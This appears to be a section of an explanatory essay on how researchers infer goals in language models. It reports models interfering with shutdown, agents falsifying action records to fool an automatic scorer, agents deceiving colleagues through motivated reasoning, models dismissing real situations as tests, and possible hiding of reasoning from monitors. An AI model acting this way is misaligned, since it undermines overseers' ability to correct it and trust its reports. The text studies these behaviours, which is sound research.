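A model's interference leaves three possible explanations, and its compliance still leaves two. Rajamanoharan and Nanda think it quite plausible that the models recognized the experiment as contrived and did not feel threatened. If so, even their compliance with a shutdown that would wipe them is weaker evidence against self-preservation than it looks.

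One might assume a drive in a language model based on how developers build it, as Dennett does for the mouse based on natural selection. A language model learns by reducing a measure of its prediction errors, so perhaps it wants to reduce them. Smith and colleagues reply that this is like saying every animal's goal is to spread its genes. Spreading genes is a goal only in Okasha's evolutionary sense, and citing it leaves out the hunger that would help an observer explain a particular act.

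Changing the situation to test an explanation is also harder with a language model. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to deceive its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test this by having the owner act sceptically. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, that suggests a learned response.

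This works because the owner's scepticism leaves the dog's other beliefs and desires mostly unchanged. A language model's beliefs depend far more on the text it is given, and models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a part in it. An experimenter who rewrites the situation to change one fact may therefore also change the model's other beliefs or the character it is playing.

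Another difficulty is that many models only produce text. If a person says that a safe is empty and then goes to take money from it, the action shows that they believe otherwise. When a text-only model contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement expresses its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act, such as ones that write and run programs. ExploitGym's agents did act, which is partly why METR could say as much as it did.

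### Written reasoning as evidence

Language models can provide a kind of evidence that chicks and rats cannot, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers call this text the *chain of thought*, and an observer who reads it may find the desire and the belief stated in plain words.

A stated motive explains an act only if it helped to cause it, as Davidson required of a person's reasons for vacuuming early in the morning. Smith and colleagues give a reason to think that stated motives often do. Models at the time had trouble carrying out complicated plans without writing them down, so when an act was complicated enough, the writing helped to produce it. This argument does not cover simple acts, and Smith and colleagues expect it to weaken as models learn to do more without writing, to hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text, or to reason in a form other than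 language.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda used written reasoning in the safest way, as a hypothesis about the motive that they then tested. When Gemini was told to comply and didn't do so at once, it always wrote that it had to find a way to complete its task, or at least not lose its work. They checked whether this was the motive by changing the instructions and the timing of the shutdown. An experimenter could go further and edit the reasoning. If she deleted every mention of the unfinished problems and the model still interfered, those passages probably didn't cause the interference.

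METR had to rely more heavily on the agents' reasoning, but it had some grounds for doing so. The agents were keen to falsify the record of their actions, which they expected the scorer to read. At least 96 of the records contain false entries, though those METR found were all small, obvious tests. The agents were not so keen to alter their reasoning, and one wrote that their thoughts might not be recorded at all, so they had little motive to disguise their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer.

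A model may reason badly about itself even when it doesn't disguise its reasoning. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which AI agents assigned tasks on behalf of four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, had told friends in confidence that they refused to work with a colleague, Bob, who had repeatedly harassed people. One of the two had to work with him, and other agents kept asking for reasons. Alice's agent could not tell the truth about her reason, keep it confidential and get her the task she wanted at the same time. It could stay honest and discreet by declining to explain or by giving way, but then she might not get the task.

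Taraz and colleagues ran 140 such agents on models that anyone can download and run. Of these, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but 107 of the 135 made false claims or presented some other true consideration as their real reason. An agent might say that Alice was well suited to the other task after reading a message in which she admitted that she was unprepared for it.

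In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence that a claim was wrong, then concluded that it was not really false. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, because the conclusion someone wants to reach influences how they reason. The text does not show a simple plan to lie, and it supports two explanations. An observer who reads only the end of such a passage would say that the agent believed its claim, so the falsehood came from bad reasoning, like the lemonade seller's wrong change. One who reads the earlier lines would say that the agent knew better and misled its colleagues to protect Alice.

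For this reason, Taraz and colleagues define deception by what an agent does and treat the intentions it writes down only as "supporting snapshots". Some of their evidence does not depend on the agents' written reasoning, and it shows that instructions affected what the agents revealed. With no instruction about confidentiality, about 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. This fell to 29% with a general instruction to keep private matters private, and to 1% with a strong and specific one.

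The experiment is also relevant to the agents that wondered whether a shutdown message was part of a puzzle. Taraz and colleagues mention an incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents kept reasoning that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people on the internet. If a model is inclined to finish its task, it is convenient for it to conclude that "this is only a test". The motive may then have produced the belief, and correcting the belief with better evidence might not change what the model does.

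### What researchers learned from apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warn that researchers may be reading too much into such behaviour. They compare research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They think AI researchers risk repeating these mistakes.

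In a famous anecdote, Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language, signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, as some people thought, or she may just have signed the two things she saw, the water and then the bird. We can't tell which from the anecdote alone. A single transcript in which a model writes that self-preservation is critical has much the same weakness as evidence.

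Smith and colleagues defend attributing beliefs and goals to language models, though they too warn against doing so carelessly. Like Dennett, they judge such attributions by how well they predict behaviour. For example, a programmer may say that Gemini is confused because it *thinks* she is using a different tool. This explanation helps her work out what to change, so she tells Gemini which tool she has, and its advice improves.

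The defence is sound, but it applies only to attributions that someone has used to make predictions. In the shutdown experiment, assuming that the models wanted to finish the problems predicted their behaviour better than assuming that they wanted to survive. An attribution that a researcher makes after reading one transcript and never uses to predict anything is not justified. Summerfield's warning and the defence are therefore both reasons to run much the same experiments.

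Refusing to use such terms can also be a mistake. The forum post *Making the "stance" explicit* considers the remark that GPT, a family of language models, is "just a text predictor". "Text predictor" correctly describes what developers originally trained the models to do, but "just" adds the claim that no other kind of explanation is worth trying, which does not follow. The post describes it as useful to attribute beliefs, but not goals, to models that have learned only to predict text. If that is right, an observer can decide separately whether to use each term.

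Palisade Research thinks that behaviour will become a less reliable guide to motives as models get better at recognizing tests, since a model may behave well because it shares our values or because it knows that someone is watching. It plans to examine the internal workings of models that outsiders can run, and to vary instructions, situations and model versions systematically, whereas ape researchers could not repeat the same interaction with Washoe many times and change one detail each time.

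### Consistent error and scatter

A researcher who can repeat a situation can also find out whether a model goes wrong in the same way each time. This matters because consistent errors invite an explanation by a goal, whereas errors that scatter in all directions do not. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues measure the difference with a standard result from statistics. If a model answers the same question many times, then

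average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers.

The first term is the consistent part of the error, which statisticians call bias, and the second is the scatter. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from scatter the model's *incoherence*.

The lemonade stand provides a simple example, with invented answers from three sellers who each owe 13 cents.

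| Change the seller gives | Average squared error | Consistent part | Scatter | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 11 cents | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 or 15 cents, equally often | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 11 or 13 cents, equally often | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The first two sellers are equally far from the right change on average, but only the first gives customers any reason to suspect him of cheating.

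Hägele and colleagues found that, across all the tasks and advanced models they measured, the share of error that came from scatter grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several experiments larger, more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones. If these findings also hold for tasks that take days, many failures on such tasks will need to be explained as errors, and an observer who looks for a hidden goal behind each one will usually be wrong.

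Consistent error does not show that there is a goal behind it, though. A boy who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger makes the same mistake every time without meaning to. A model with a goal can also behave inconsistently. If it interprets the shutdown message as part of the puzzle in some runs and as a genuine warning in others, its behaviour will vary even though its goal stays the same.

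The result also depends on what the observer measures. When the outcome has only two values, such as complying or resisting, the incoherence score gives no information beyond the failure rate. A model that wrongly resists in a fraction *p* of runs has an average squared error of *p*, made up of *p*² from consistent error and *p*(1 − *p*) from scatter. Its incoherence, the share of the error due to scatter, is therefore 1 − *p*. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs, so its incoherence would be 33%, which is the share of runs in which it complied.

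Describing what the model did instead of complying is more informative than saying only that it did not comply. When nobody had told Gemini to allow the shutdown, it sometimes tried to hand in its answers early and sometimes tried to save its results. An observer who recorded only its next act would treat the difference as random variation, but one who recorded whether the act would help to deliver the answers would count both as the same response.
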